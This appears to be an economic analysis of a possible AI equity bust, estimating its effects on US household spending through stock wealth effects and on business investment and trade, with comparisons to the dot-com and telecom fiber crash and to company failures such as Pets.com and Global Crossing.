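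In a simple example, workers in each of two counties earn $1 billion a year. Residents of the first county own $4 billion of shares, and residents of the second own $1 billion. If the market falls by 10 percent, residents of the first lose $400 million and residents of the second lose $100 million, although both counties face the same national economy. If shops and restaurants then cut more jobs in the first county, the likely reason is that their customers feel poorer.

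Chodorow-Reich and colleagues measured each county's stock wealth from the dividends reported on tax returns between 1989 and 2015, adding an estimate for retirement accounts. Each extra dollar of stock wealth raised yearly pay in the county by about 2.2 cents after seven quarters. Employment rose too, most clearly in shops, restaurants and hotels, which depend on local customers. It did not rise in farming, mining and manufacturing, whose customers are mostly elsewhere. This supports the explanation that stock wealth raised local spending, because a general boom in rich counties would probably have lifted those industries as well.

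"Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy" estimates the change in household spending from the change in local pay, allowing for the extra income that each round of spending creates and for the part of sales that goes to workers. It finds that households spend 3.2 cents more for each extra dollar of share wealth, an effect reached about two years after share prices change. It also estimates that, if the central bank did nothing, a 20 percent rise in share prices would raise total pay across the country by at least 1.7 percent and hours worked by at least 0.7 percent. If falls have an equal and opposite effect, and the effect grows in proportion to the change in prices, a 35 percent fall would cut pay by at least about 3 percent and hours by at least about 1.2 percent.

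This is the most convincing estimate of the wealth effect, but the data end in 2015, and a comparison between counties cannot detect anything that affects all of them equally. The estimate also depends on nothing else hitting wealthy counties when shares fall. That might not hold in an AI equity bust, since many AI employees live in places where people own a lot of stock. The study does adjust for each county's mix of industries.

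Other estimates of how much spending changes with each dollar of share wealth range from almost nothing to 15 cents. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues cite a Swedish study, based on unusually good records of what individuals own, that found about 3 cents among the top 30 percent of earners, which contradicts the 0.8 cents that Beach and her coauthors found for rich Americans. Some older American studies found 5 to 15 cents, although later data weakened that result, and two comparisons of US states found almost nothing. Fortune reported an estimate of 5 cents from the consultancy Oxford Economics, up from less than 2 cents in 2010.

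### The formula and its results

A single line of arithmetic turns these estimates into a fall in spending:

percentage change in consumption = MPC × (household stock wealth ÷ yearly consumption) × percentage change in share prices

Consumption ran at about $22.5 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2026, according to Econbrowser's *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (2026), a post by the economist Menzie Chinn. Stock wealth of $74.0 trillion is 3.29 times that. In the reference scenario, a 35 percent fall in share prices, households would lose $25.9 trillion. At 3.2 cents per dollar they would cut yearly spending by about $830 billion:

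0.032 × 3.29 × 35% = 3.7%

In early 2000 households owned about $13 trillion of shares and consumed about $6.6 trillion a year, a ratio of 1.97. The same 35 percent fall would have cut consumption by 2.2 percent. Because stock wealth has grown relative to consumption, the damage would be two-thirds larger today, even if people react to each lost dollar as they did then.

| MPC out of stock wealth | 25% fall, 2026 | 35% fall, 2026 | 50% fall, 2026 | 35% fall, early 2000 |
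|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 0.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| 2.7 cents | 2.2% | 3.1% | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| 3.2 cents | 2.6% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.2% |
| 5 cents | 4.1% | 5.8% | 8.2% | 3.4% |

These percentages are cuts relative to what households would otherwise have spent, and they build up over about two years. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, consumption grew by 2.5 percent. If that pace would otherwise have continued, the reference scenario at 3.2 cents would leave consumption growing by about 0.7 percent a year, and the 50 percent case would stop growth. The formula covers only the direct reaction to lost wealth, so any spending that people cut because they lose their jobs would add to these totals.

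The results are slightly too low for a fall that starts from the October peak. The S&P 500 rose about 6 percent between late June and 6 October, which would put household stock wealth at the peak near $79 trillion and raise every 2026 figure in the table by about 6 percent. The calculation also assumes that all household shares fall as much as the S&P 500, but some of the $74.0 trillion is in foreign or privately owned companies, whose value might fall less.

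Economists who use the formula get similar answers when they start from similar assumptions. Baker (2026), in *Mysteries of the AI Bubble*, assumed that shares fall 30 percent and that households cut spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost, which reduces spending by $720 billion a year. Chinn, in Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), considered a loss of $3 trillion, about what the market had lost in one week in early November. He estimated a cut of $80 billion, or about a third of a percent of consumption, and concluded that such a loss would slow consumption growth but not make total output shrink. That conclusion is reasonable for a $3 trillion loss, but the loss in the reference scenario is more than eight times as large.

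### Whether spending depends more on shares than in 2000

In their Atlanta Fed study, Mitra and Rapach also base their estimate on household wealth, the part of it held in shares, and how much households change their spending for each extra dollar of stock wealth. They project that drops of 25, 35 and 50 percent in the S&P 500 would lead to falls in inflation-adjusted consumption that are large by historical standards. They find that consumption has become more responsive to stock wealth over time.

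This seems to conflict with Beach and colleagues' finding that spending had become less sensitive to wealth. They estimate that the MPC out of all wealth fell from 3.3–3.4 cents in the 1990s and early 2000s to just under 2.7 cents by about 2016. They attribute nearly all of the decline to the growing share of wealth held by high-income households.

Both findings can be true, because households may react less to each dollar but have many more dollars at stake. If they cut spending by 3.4 cents for each dollar lost, a 10 percent fall in shares lowers consumption by 0.67 percent at the wealth of 2000. At 2.6 cents, Chinn's figure for recent years, and the wealth of 2026, the same fall lowers consumption by 0.86 percent, a response more than a quarter stronger than in 2000. But this calculation uses figures for wealth in general, which may not hold for shares. If the right figure for shares has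 fallen to 1 cent, the response is half as strong as in 2000.

In *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?*, Bigot and Espic (2026) of the Banque de France modeled quarterly consumption growth using changes in incomes, government benefits, credit, share prices and unemployment. In their model, consumption also tends to return to its long-run relationship with income and wealth. They found that rising household wealth explained about half of the 2.1 percent growth in US consumption in 2025. Chinn describes this as the effect of stock wealth, with a marginal propensity to consume (MPC) of 2.7 cents per dollar. Bigot and Espic refer to household wealth more broadly, though shares gained far more than homes that year.

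The formula gives a similar answer. Household stock wealth grew by $9.3 trillion in 2025. At 2.7 cents per dollar, that implies $250 billion in extra spending, or 1.2 percent of that year's consumption. But this agreement is not independent evidence, because Bigot and Espic estimated their model on data from 1990 to 2019, so their result for 2025 assumes that households still react to wealth as they did then. France's statistics office, INSEE (2026), estimated that wealth effects added only 0.1 percentage points to US growth in 2025, which would imply an MPC of about a third of a cent.

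### The case for a much smaller effect

Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, argued in November 2026 that the MPC since the pandemic has been only about 1 cent. According to Baker, Furman's reasoning is that stock wealth has grown enormously in five years, yet consumption is not an especially large share of GDP. If households did not raise their spending much as shares rose, they have little to cut when shares fall.

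Household stock wealth grew by $35 trillion from the end of 2022 to June 2026. If each added dollar raises yearly spending by 3.2 cents, this growth should eventually add $1.1 trillion to yearly consumption, or 5 percent of the total.

Baker suggests that some of the missing spending went into housing. National accounts treat buying a home as investment, so a family that stretches to afford an expensive house does not appear to be consuming more. The cost of buying has risen about 20 percent more than rents since the pandemic. Counting that difference as consumption would add about $530 billion a year, roughly half of the missing spending. Baker calls the idea speculative, and it also depends on homeowners thinking of these payments as spending.

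A simpler explanation is that share prices take about two years to have their full effect on household spending. Only $16.6 trillion of the $35 trillion gain had come by the end of 2024, early enough to have its full effect by the end of 2026. At 3.2 cents per dollar, that would have added about $530 billion to spending.

Consumption's share of GDP is also a poor measure, because heavy company spending on data centers can make GDP grow faster than consumption even if households are spending freely. It is better to compare consumption with after-tax income. The Federal Reserve figures imply that households' after-tax income was about $23.7 trillion, at a yearly rate, in the second quarter of 2026. Consumption in the following quarter was about 95 percent of that, compared with about 91 percent in 2000. Households are spending an unusually large part of their incomes, as one would expect if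 stock wealth mattered. High living costs could have the same effect, so this does not prove that the MPC is still 3.2 cents, but it makes 1 cent look too low.

The bear market of 2022 gives Furman's side some support. American stock holdings fell by a quarter relative to GDP that year, and consumption growth slowed but stayed positive, as The Economist's *Rich and retail investors keep pouring cash into stocks* notes. But households still had unusually large savings from the pandemic, and shares had recovered by early 2024, before the fall would have had its full effect on spending. RSM puts the MPC even lower than Furman does, at 0.8 cents, using the asset estimates of Beach and her coauthors.

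The most credible estimates range from 1 to 3.2 cents, which would reduce consumption by 1.2 to 3.7 percent in the reference scenario. The upper half of the range seems more likely, because only the county comparison, among these American estimates, properly separates cause from effect.

### Why consumption kept growing after 2000

US consumption, adjusted for inflation, grew by about 2.5 percent in both 2001 and 2002, while households lost roughly half of their stock wealth. Anyone who expects a fall in share prices to reduce household spending by a large amount has to explain why consumption kept growing in those years.

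Part of the answer is that 2.5 percent was a sharp slowdown from consumption growth of about 5 percent a year from 1998 to 2000. Household stock wealth roughly doubled between late 1995 and early 2000. At 3.2 cents of spending per dollar of wealth, this added a little under 1 percentage point a year to consumption growth. The 49 percent fall in the S&P 500 should then have cut consumption by about 3.1 percent over several years. Losing the earlier gains and taking on these cuts would have slowed consumption growth by 1.5 to 2 percentage points a year, which is most of the slowdown that occurred.

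But incomes were also growing more slowly, so something must have supported spending. The saving rate also suggests this. If households had cut consumption by 3.1 percent and nothing else had changed, the saving rate would have risen by nearly 3 percentage points. It rose by only about 1 point between 2000 and 2002.

Rising house prices probably did the most to offset the effect of share losses on spending. US house prices rose by about a quarter between March 2000 and October 2002, which added roughly $3 trillion to household wealth. Estimates of how much households spend each year from an extra dollar of housing wealth run from about 2.7 cents, in a study that Chodorow-Reich and colleagues cite, to the 5 cents that Beach and her coauthors found. Those figures imply $80 billion to $150 billion of extra spending a year. The loss on shares would have cut spending by about $200 billion, so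 housing offset between 40 and 75 percent of that cut.

Rising house prices are unlikely to offset the effect of a share crash this time. Even if households spent 5 cents of each extra dollar of housing wealth, homes would have to gain a third of their value to offset the fall in spending in the reference scenario. The total value of American homes, including newly built ones, grew by only about 2 percent in 2025. Baker expects a plunge in AI shares to push house prices down, because it would remove eager buyers and force some owners to sell. Lower house prices would then reduce household spending further.

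Cheap credit supported household spending in 2001 and 2002, when carmakers offered interest-free loans and millions of homeowners replaced their mortgages with cheaper ones. Credit is expensive in 2026. *AI wealth effect* (Peck and Phillips, 2026) reports that the yield on ten-year government bonds rose above 5.30 percent on 1 October. Yields were also high in early 2000, above 6 percent, but later fell, and they could fall again. Even then, many homeowners still have mortgages from 2020 and 2021 at around 3 percent and would gain nothing from refinancing unless rates fell extremely far. But household debt is only 0.90 times yearly after-tax income, close to its lowest level since the late 1990s, so households could borrow more if loans became cheap.

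Tax cuts gave households extra money at a good time, with rebates of up to $600 per couple in the summer of 2001. Congress could cut taxes again, although the government had a budget surplus in 2000 and owes $34.9 trillion in 2026.

The dot-com crash took two and a half years, and households needed about two more years to react fully, so the damage was gradual. Households would probably react just as slowly in 2026, but share prices might fall faster. If the market lost 35 percent within a few months, most of the cut in spending would come within two years instead of four. A 35 percent fall would also leave households with about $48 trillion of shares, slightly more than they owned at the end of 2023. Those that never got used to their recent gains would have less reason to cut back.

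**Concentrated ownership** is the hardest explanation to judge. It holds that the losses of 2000 to 2002 did little harm because they fell mostly on rich people, who barely change their spending when shares fall. If so, the same would hold even more strongly in 2026. But rich households did react to the earlier boom. *Disentangling the Wealth Effect* (Maki and Palumbo, 2001) found that the fall in American saving during the 1990s came almost entirely from the fifth of households with the highest incomes. *Heterogeneity and Aggregate Consumption* (Debortoli and Galí, 2025) also casts doubt on the explanation. It added measures of wealth and income inequality to a standard model of total consumption and found that they made almost no difference. This weakens the explanation but doesn't settle the question, because the test concerns movements in total consumption, not the reaction to a dollar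 of stock wealth.

Recent spending patterns suggest that the rich still spend more when share prices rise. An economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that retail spending had split between richer and poorer groups in much the same way as financial wealth, and warned that a market correction could hurt retail spending (Chakrabarti, 2026). Researchers will not be able to test this with official wealth data for some time, because the figures due on 10 December 2026 stop at the end of September, a week before the S&P 500 peaked.

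## From share prices to business investment

American consumption kept growing through the recession of 2001, so the weakness in output came mainly from companies. Business investment, adjusted for inflation, fell 2.4 percent in 2001 and 6.9 percent in 2002. It made up 14 to 15 percent of GDP, so the fall reduced output by about 1.3 percent over the two years. In 2026 companies are again spending heavily on one technology, on a larger scale than in 2000, but much of the money goes to foreign suppliers.

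### Why companies invest less when their shares fall

A company can pay for a data center by selling new shares, but the lower its share price, the more of the company its existing owners must give up to raise the same amount. If a company worth $100 billion raises $10 billion this way, the existing owners give up 9 percent of it. If its market value halves before the sale, they give up 17 percent.

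The economist James Tobin proposed the related rule that companies should build when the stock market values a new asset at more than it costs. If investors value a $1 billion data center at $1.5 billion, building it makes the owners $500 million richer. If they value it at $800 million, building it makes the owners poorer, and a company that needs more capacity would do better to buy a rival.

Companies that need no new money may also cut investment. Directors may take a falling share price as a sign that demand will disappoint, and shareholders who welcomed big projects during the boom may ask for cash instead. Economists disagree about how much this matters, because bad news about demand lowers both share prices and investment. Randall Morck, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny (1990), in *The Stock Market and Investment*, found that share prices explained little of companies' investment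 beyond what sales and cash flow already explained. If they are right, much of the investment slump after 2000 would have happened even without a stock market crash, because demand would still have fallen short of the boom's forecasts.

Wrong forecasts do a lot of damage because equipment orders depend on how fast demand grows. A telecom carrier with 100 units of capacity that expects traffic to double will order another 100. If it then expects growth of only 50 percent, it orders 50. The supplier's sales to that carrier fall by half, even though traffic is still growing fast. If the carrier discovers that it already owns 200 units, it may order nothing for a year or more.

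Business investment usually reacts to share prices with a delay. In Econbrowser's *Imagine* (2026), Menzie Chinn pointed out that US share prices peaked at the end of the first quarter of 2000 and business investment peaked in the fourth. Chinn showed that the same lag, counted from the late-May 2026 peak in big technology shares, would put the next investment peak in the first quarter of 2027. Counting from the S&P 500's October record instead would put it in the third quarter. A single episode is a weak guide, however, and Chinn gave another reason to doubt the comparison, as most of the big technology companies had been able to pay for their investment out of past profits.

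That objection was good in July 2026 but has since weakened. Alphabet and Amazon had negative free cash flow in the second quarter, meaning their capital spending exceeded their cash from operations. 金融界's *摩根士丹利研报，七家科技巨头，AI表外承诺超3.1万亿美元* (2026) reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that the big technology companies will spend more than $1.2 trillion in 2027 and take in about $1 trillion. They would have to raise the remaining $200 billion or so from lenders and shareholders. Meta was already selling $35 billion of new stock in October, according to Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026). If its shares fell 35 percent, it would have to issue 54 percent more of them to raise the same amount.

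### The fiber overbuild

In the late 1990s telecom companies laid fiber-optic cable across the United States and under the oceans because they expected internet traffic to grow enormously. Many of them believed that it was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold each year. In *Internet growth*, Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T's research laboratory, found that traffic had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996 but had since only roughly doubled each year.

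*Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) estimates monthly traffic on the main US networks, in terabytes. The last column below shows what traffic would have been if it had doubled every 100 days from December 1996.

| December | Estimated traffic | Traffic if it had doubled every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
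| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37,000,000 |

By the end of 2000, the popular claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months overstated traffic by a factor of more than a thousand. Anyone could have checked it with simple arithmetic. Odlyzko calculated that if traffic had doubled at that rate since 1994, each of the world's internet users would have been receiving about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. Most users had modems that could handle no more than 28,000 bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

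The claim spread partly because official sources repeated it. *off-topic: historical query concerning the Internet bubble* (Odlyzko, 2010) recounts that a US Commerce Department paper of April 1998 attributed it to UUNet, a large network operator owned by WorldCom. In a follow-up message, Odlyzko explained that UUNet's executives had mostly been talking about the capacity of their own network, not traffic on the whole internet. More than a dozen companies built expensive networks relying on the claim, according to Neowin's *Wildly optimistic data drove telecoms to build fiber glut*.

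Competition made the overbuilding worse. EconoFact describes how entrepreneurs race to build the first network and capture the market, as they did with railroads, until they have built far more capacity than customers need. If ten carriers each plan to serve a fifth of the market, together they will build twice the capacity needed, even if they forecast total demand correctly.

Meanwhile, engineers learned to send many colors of light through one strand of glass. In 1995 a typical long-distance strand carried a single signal of 2.5 gigabits per second. By 2000 the best equipment could send 80 signals of 10 gigabits each, more than 300 times as much. Carriers could add capacity by changing the electronics at the ends of a cable, so they had little use for many of the new cables they were laying.

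Cheap network capacity created only a little of the demand that optimists expected. When the British academic network JANET doubled the capacity of its link to the United States in May 1998, its traffic rose by less than a third, according to records that Coffman and Odlyzko checked. JANET's managers had announced that users were filling the new capacity quickly. On the Swiss academic network's link, traffic grew 88 percent a year from May 1996 to February 2001 while capacity grew 165 percent a year, so the share of the link in use fell by four-fifths over the period.

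Prices on transatlantic routes were falling rapidly by early 2001. Carriers that had borrowed to build networks could not earn enough to pay their debts, and many went bankrupt. In Coffman and Odlyzko's account, the crash came when investors realized how far capacity exceeded traffic.

The carriers' suppliers lost their orders suddenly. In the quarter to January 2001 Cisco's sales were 55 percent higher than a year earlier. In the next quarter they fell 30 percent, and the company wrote off more than $2 billion of unsold equipment and parts. Lucent and Nortel, which depended more heavily on telecom carriers, did much worse. Lucent's yearly sales fell from about $29 billion in 2000 to $12 billion in 2002, and Nortel's from about $30 billion to less than $11 billion.

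### The investment and trade slump of 2001

Total US investment was growing at 8 percent a year in early 2000 but shrinking by the third quarter of 2001, according to S&P Global. It took 11 quarters to regain its peak, compared with 23 after the 2008 crisis. The total includes housing, which held up well in 2001, so it understates how weak companies' own investment was. Companies largely spared research and development, on which they spent $202 billion in 2000 and only slightly less the next year, according to Semafor's *Bubble or not, there's nothing artificial about the AI boom*.

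The slump spread abroad mainly through trade. World trade volumes fell 7 percent between December 2000 and the end of 2001 and took almost two years to recover. US imports also fell by about 7 percent. US exports fell 12 percent within four quarters and did not regain their peak for 13 quarters, partly because the dollar was strong.

Countries that exported electronics suffered most directly. In 2001 output fell by more than 1 percent in both Taiwan and Singapore, a worse result than in the United States, where the crash began. South Korea, with a larger and more varied economy, avoided a recession even though world sales of memory chips collapsed. The Asia-Pacific region also kept growing, helped by China, where output rose by more than 8 percent.

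### AI capital spending and commitments

The four largest hyperscalers, or operators of giant cloud data centers, are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. Together they spent about $410 billion on long-lived assets in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (2026) puts their expected total for 2026 at $745 billion. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion.

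US GDP is running at about $32.5 trillion a year, so $745 billion is 2.3 percent of it. At the peak in 2000, US telecom carriers invested roughly $120 billion, or 1.2 percent of GDP. By this measure the AI boom is about twice as large. But early in 2026 the IMF found that investment in all information technology, a broader measure, was about as large a share of US output as in the dot-com boom.

Spending by hyperscalers is only a rough measure of AI investment. It includes projects unrelated to AI but leaves out data centers that other companies build and rent to the hyperscalers (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*).

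The same four companies and Oracle have also promised to spend more than $3 trillion. IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), relaying a count by Bloomberg, divides this into $1.3 trillion of leases that have not yet begun and $1.9 trillion of other purchases. Alphabet's commitments exceeded $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. The totals include some items unrelated to data centers, such as films and consumer gadgets.

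Three of the companies published detailed figures for 30 September, which Sean (2026), in *Purchase Commitments, Explained*, compiled.

| Company | Purchase commitments | Due soonest | Leases not yet begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $924 billion | $213 billion within 12 months | $131 billion |
| Meta | $455 billion | $167 billion by the end of 2027 | $356 billion |
| Amazon | $254 billion | $78 billion by the end of 2027, for property and equipment only | $165 billion |

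The companies count differently, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Where a price or quantity can vary, Alphabet reports the maximum it might owe and Amazon reports the minimum. Amazon also leaves out ordinary open orders, which it can generally cancel. Alphabet's total includes about $122 billion of mostly open orders, which are probably the easiest part to cut or delay.

Most of the rest would be expensive to get out of. Meta's $455 billion covers only contracts that it cannot cancel. Alphabet's energy contracts generally require it to pay for a minimum amount of power even if it doesn't use it, and some run until 2054. Oracle's leases generally last 15 to 19 years, according to Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026). Meta's first lease on its Hyperion data center in Louisiana lasts only four years, but Meta has promised to cover bondholders'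 losses if it moves out early, according to 董's *AI暗雷！美科技巨头表外负债膨胀至3万亿美元，约为年资本开支的5倍*.

The parties could in theory renegotiate these contracts, as Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) notes, but many developers and suppliers have used them to obtain loans, and their lenders would resist changes. Morgan Stanley thinks this leaves very little room to renegotiate if demand is weaker than expected, according to 赵's *AI资本局*.

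The contracts still allow a large cut in new investment. Amazon's firm commitments for property and equipment in 2027 come to $64 billion, less than a third of what it plans to spend in 2026. Alphabet has much less freedom over the next year, because the $213 billion it owes within 12 months exceeds its capital budget for 2026, although some of that money is for energy and other running costs. The leases total $1.3 trillion, but spread over 15 to 20 years that is between $65 billion and $87 billion a year. A company can also honor every contract it has signed while signing no new ones, which would be enough to stop its suppliers' growth.

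The hyperscalers' customers still want more capacity than they can get, whereas the fiber networks were mostly idle. Amazon's cloud business said in October that it was sold out into 2028, according to Second Order by TKN. But a long waiting list can disappear quickly. In 2000 Cisco's customers also faced shortages, and some ordered the same equipment from several suppliers and later canceled the extra orders. The consulting firm Bain estimated that justifying the AI buildout would take about $2 trillion in revenue a year by 2030, according to *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big*.

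### What a cut of one third would do to GDP

If the four hyperscalers cut their capital spending by a third from its 2026 level, they would spend about $248 billion less a year. That is 0.76 percent of US GDP, but the direct loss of American output would be smaller because much of the equipment comes from abroad.

When Microsoft buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, US investment and imports both rise by $1 million. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so neither buying the server nor canceling the order changes GDP. Chinn compared investment in information equipment and software with imports of computers and chips in *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (Econbrowser, 2026). The two roughly canceled out in every recent quarter except the second quarter of 2026.

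Other estimates of the offset from imports are smaller. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reported calculations by Soto and his coauthors at the Federal Reserve of how much AI investment added to annualized GDP growth. In the last quarter of 2025, it added 0.75 percentage points before subtracting imports and 0.14 after. In the first quarter of 2026, imports subtracted 0.45 points from a boost of 1.18, leaving 0.73. Over the two quarters together, imports offset 55 percent of the boost. The bank ING estimated that computing and software investment accounted for 44 percent of GDP growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026, or 36 percent after subtracting imports, which implies an offset of 18 percent.

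| Share offset by imports | Basis | Direct loss of US output from a one-third cut |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gross figure | $248 billion, 0.76% of GDP |
| 18% | ING, year to second quarter of 2026 | $203 billion, 0.63% |
| 55% | Soto and colleagues, two quarters together | $112 billion, 0.34% |
| 81% | Soto and colleagues, last quarter of 2025 | $46 billion, 0.14% |
| 100% | Chinn, most quarters | About zero |

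The 55 percent figure is a reasonable middle estimate, but the true offset could well be higher. Both ING and the Federal Reserve economists include software, which is mostly written in the United States, while a data center contains much more imported hardware. Computing parts account for as much as three-quarters of a data center's cost, and most of that money goes abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI boosted US economy by basically zero in 2025*.

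Subtracting imports may also hide some of the American loss. PulseAugur's *AI Imports Surge, Complicating US GDP Forecasts* notes that part of the value of a server from Taiwan comes from chips that Nvidia designed in California. If hyperscalers bought fewer of these servers, Nvidia's profits, which are American income, would fall.

GDP growth would fall by more than these figures imply, because AI spending has been rising so fast. It grew by $335 billion in 2026, about 1 percent of GDP before imports. If spending merely stayed level, that contribution to growth would disappear. If it fell by a third, the lost increase and the decline together would lower GDP growth by about 1.8 percentage points before imports, or 0.8 points after applying the 55 percent offset for imports.

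Even so, the direct loss from lower AI investment looks small compared with the possible loss from lower household spending. In the reference scenario, households would spend about $830 billion less a year if they cut spending by 3.2 cents for each dollar of lost stock wealth, and about $260 billion less if they cut it by 1 cent. The Economist's *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand could spark global recession* also expects the effect on consumers to be much larger than the effect of lost AI investment. That would reverse the pattern of 2001, when investment fell and consumption kept growing.

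But the calculation covers only four companies. In 2001 and 2002 the fall in investment spread across much of American business, and in 2026 investment by other companies was so weak that it could do little to make up for a fall in AI spending. *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in February an analyst at Pantheon, a research firm, found that US corporate investment in equipment would have been shrinking without AI.

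### The loss in Taiwan and South Korea

Imports reduce the loss of US output only by shifting it to other countries. With a 55 percent offset, a one-third cut would cost foreign suppliers about $136 billion a year in sales. They have come to depend heavily on this demand. Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* (2026) cites research by Michael Waugh of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, who found that AI-related goods made up 23 percent of US imports in 2025, up from 15 percent in 2023. Knightley at ING found that US imports of technology goods had tripled in two years to $60 billion a month.

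Taiwan is the most exposed because it makes most of the advanced chips and many of the servers. If it bore half of the $136 billion, its exporters would lose $68 billion in sales, about 7 percent of an economy of roughly $1 trillion. Taiwan's income would fall by less, since its exporters buy memory chips and machinery from other countries, but the damage could still be much worse than the recession of 2001.

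South Korea would suffer mainly from lower memory chip prices. Samsung and SK Hynix supply about 70 percent of the world's DRAM, the working memory in computers and AI servers, according to Soto and colleagues. Memory factories are so expensive that their owners keep them running when demand falls, and prices then drop steeply. Makers of phones and ordinary computers would benefit from cheaper memory, but probably not enough to offset the chip makers' losses.

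The IMF estimated that a moderate fall in AI shares, combined with tighter credit, would reduce global growth by 0.4 percentage points. It expected larger losses, concentrated in the United States and Asia, if technology investment also fell sharply.

### What would be left after a bust

Demand eventually caught up with the fiber overbuilt in the 1990s, as *Seeing Double* (O'Trakoun, 2025) notes, and glass cables can work for decades. But the first buyers fared much worse. Phone companies sold undersea capacity in 25-year contracts, but a customer whose traffic doubled each year would need eight times as much capacity after three years. Odlyzko concluded that such a contract was useful for only about three years. A cable could therefore stay useful long after its original owner had lost most of its investment.

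AI chips lose their value faster. *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff, 2026) explains that each new generation is much cheaper for the work it does, and that companies have to keep buying new equipment to get the benefit. People disagree about how long a chip remains worth using. The investor Michael Burry has argued that it is two to three years, and Amazon shortened its own estimate for some servers from six years to five in 2025 because AI technology was changing so fast. Chips also break. Meta recorded 220 interruptions caused by faulty processors or their memory during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips. That is equivalent to about 9 percent of the chips a year, although some faulty chips can be repaired.

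A Google executive said in late 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were still fully in use. Old chips can remain profitable because they cost little to run once bought. If a chip and its cooling use 1.3 kilowatts, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power costs about 10 cents an hour. The owner will keep the chip running as long as customers pay enough to cover that and some maintenance. But where electricity is scarce, the owner may replace a working chip early because a newer one can do more with the same power.

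This evidence suggests that many chips can work for five to eight years, though they probably earn most of their money in the first few. Google's experience comes from a period of very strong demand. After a bust, the same chips might still run but earn very little.

Buildings and power connections last much longer than servers. A site with a large grid connection would keep much of its value, since electricity is hard to get. Two data centers in Silicon Valley stood idle because the local utilities could not supply them, according to *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big*. But these assets are the smaller part of the spending. Alphabet is putting about 60 percent of its 2026 capital budget into servers and the rest into data centers and networking equipment, according to S&P Global (2026). If demand took eight years to catch up with an AI overbuild, most of the servers would be obsolete by then.

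The slump in orders could be shorter than the one in telecom equipment because chips have short lives. Carriers with unused fiber could wait years before they needed more, but data center owners have to replace worn-out or outdated servers to maintain their capacity. The four hyperscalers will have spent roughly $1.5 trillion from 2023 to the end of 2026. If 60 percent of that went into servers that last six years, replacing them would cost about $150 billion a year, a third of what the companies are spending on servers in 2026. The bill would be lower if new chips did the same work for less money, or if the owners decided they had built too much and retired old servers without replacing them.

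## How companies failed: WorldCom, Global Crossing and the internet start-ups

Many companies went bankrupt after 2000, having built websites and fiber networks for customers who never came. The harm depended largely on how a company had raised its money. A start-up that had spent its shareholders' cash left few debts, while a network builder that had borrowed billions left unpaid lenders but also a working network. WorldCom, the largest failure, had also falsified its accounts, which made investors distrust other companies' profits. AI firms also differ in how they raise money, so a fall in AI shares threatens some of them far more than others.

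### Start-ups that ran out of cash

Most internet start-ups lost money every month and covered the loss with investors' money. A simple sum gives the time such a company has left if it raises nothing more:

months left = cash ÷ monthly loss

Ten days after the Nasdaq's peak, the Barron's article *Burning Up* (Willoughby, 2000) reported how long 207 internet companies could last if they kept losing money at the same rate and raised no more. At least 51 were on course to run out of cash within twelve months. Companies had usually been able to raise more money during the boom, but US venture capital investment fell from about $100 billion in 2000 to just over $20 billion in 2002, and few companies without profits could still sell shares to the public.

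Pets.com, which sold pet supplies online, raised $82.5 million by going public in February 2000. It lost about $147 million in the first nine months of that year, so the share sale covered about five months of losses at that rate. In November, after failing to find a buyer or new investors, it announced that it was closing. Shareholders and about 300 employees bore most of the loss.

The research firm Webmergers counted 225 closures of internet companies in 2000 and 537 in 2001. It estimated that investors had funded at least 7,000 such companies, so about a tenth closed in those two years. Many others sold themselves to rivals, often for very little. Brent Goldfarb, David Kirsch and David Miller found in *Was There Too Little Entry During the Dot Com Era?* (2007) that about half of the dot-com firms in their sample lasted at least five years, a survival rate no worse than in other new industries.

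Raising money before the crash helped some companies survive. Amazon was also losing money, but it raised about $670 million from European bond buyers in February 2000, a few weeks before the Nasdaq peaked. It reported its first quarterly profit almost two years later.

### Global Crossing

Global Crossing laid fiber-optic cable under the oceans and between large cities. According to *The Ghosts of Bubbles Past*, an investment newsletter (Sharp, 2026), the company began in March 1997, sold shares to the public 18 months later and built a network reaching 27 countries. In 2001 it raised another $1 billion and declared the network "fully funded". It filed for bankruptcy 221 days later, on 28 January 2002, with debts of about $12.4 billion. This was the fifth-largest US bankruptcy by assets between 1980 and July 2002, according to The Christian Science Monitor (2002).

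A company like this can fail even when its assets work and customers pay to use them. Suppose a builder borrows $6 billion at 10 percent interest to lay a network. It sells $1.5 billion of capacity a year, spends $600 million on running the network and $600 million on interest, and keeps $300 million. If the price of capacity falls by 30 percent, sales drop to $1.05 billion and the builder is $150 million short each year. But the network still brings in $450 million more than it costs to run, so a new owner without the debt would keep running it.

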